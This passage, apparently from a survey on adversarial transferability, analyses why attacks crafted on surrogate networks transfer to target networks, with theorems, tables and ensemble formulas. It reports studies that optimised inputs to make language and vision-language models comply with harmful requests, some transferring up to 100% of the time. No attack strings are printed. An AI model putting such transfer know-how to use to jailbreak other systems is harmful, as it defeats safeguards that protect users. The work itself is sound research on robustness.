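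| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Switching from standard to robust surrogates lowered accuracy by 35 points on robust targets and by only 6 points on standard ones. The experiment did not measure gradient alignment, but one would expect this pattern if robust networks resemble each other. Comparing the two columns is less safe, because adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on clean images. The same pattern may explain why the choice of attack hardly mattered against the adversarially trained model in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where the surrogate was always a standard ResNet-50.

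### Identical functions with different representations

Two networks can also process an image differently inside and still give the same answer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues use this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) to separate attacks on the input from attacks on a network's internal signals. They write one network as $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ internal signals and $w$ is the last layer's weights. A second network uses the signals $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, for an invertible matrix $Q$. The two changes cancel, so both networks compute the same function and every attack on the input transfers perfectly.

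Now suppose the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ directly to the internal signals. It changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best perturbation of its length for the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first is the cosine of a random angle. The ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, and

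$$\Pr\big[|\text{ratio}|\ge t\big]\le 2\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(H-1)t^2\right).$$

With $H = 512$ internal signals, the ratio's average size is about 0.035, and the chance that it reaches 0.2 is below one in 10,000. As $H$ grows, the typical size shrinks only as $1/\sqrt H$, but the chance of strong transfer shrinks exponentially.

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Input perturbations worked almost as well on unseen networks as on the attacked ones, while perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer. They occasionally succeeded at the first layer, where the networks' signals may not yet have diverged much. The researchers also optimised 80 artificial input vectors to make a language model comply with harmful requests, but these were mostly ineffective on other models. By contrast, some text attacks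 optimised on two vision-language models, which accept both text and images, worked up to 100% of the time on others.

They use the same distinction to explain why earlier researchers could not transfer images that make vision-language models comply with harmful requests. In their view, an image acts on such a model more like a change to its internal signals than like ordinary input. This is an analogy and does not follow from the theorem, which treats an image like any other input. Images can transfer for other purposes, since the attacks built on 12 CLIP models made commercial chatbots describe objects that were not in the original picture.

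The theorem also shows that input attacks can transfer between networks whose internal signals are not similar. If $Q$ stretches some directions much more than others, two networks that compute the same function can have a low score on CKA, the measure Cox and Bunzel use to choose surrogates. A low CKA score therefore does not show that a target is safe from attacks made using a surrogate.

### Moving from one surrogate to many

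Pairwise theories can explain why the same adversarial example fools one target and not another, whereas the bounds for ensembles cannot, because they average over targets. But gradient alignment at the clean image cannot explain why I-FGSM often transfers worse than FGSM, since both attacks start from the same surrogate gradient. The ensemble bounds at least allow for overfitting to the surrogates, because they apply to an example chosen for its success on them.

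The linear formula can also show what happens when an attacker adds surrogates. Suppose the attacker averages $N$ surrogate gradients of equal length. Each has a cosine of $b$ with the target's gradient, and each pair of surrogates has a cosine of $a$. Expanding the squared length of the sum shows that the averaged gradient's cosine with the target is

$$\frac{b\sqrt N}{\sqrt{1+(N-1)a}}.$$

| Surrogates | Cosine with target if $a=0.1$, $b=0.1$ | Cosine with target if $a=0.5$, $b=0.1$ |
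|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.14 |

In the first case, the target is as similar to the surrogates as they are to each other, and a large ensemble gives more than three times the gain of a single surrogate. In the second, the surrogates share directions that the target lacks, and even an unlimited number of them raises the gain by only about 41%. An attacker can measure $a$ from the surrogates alone, but not $b$, which depends on the target.
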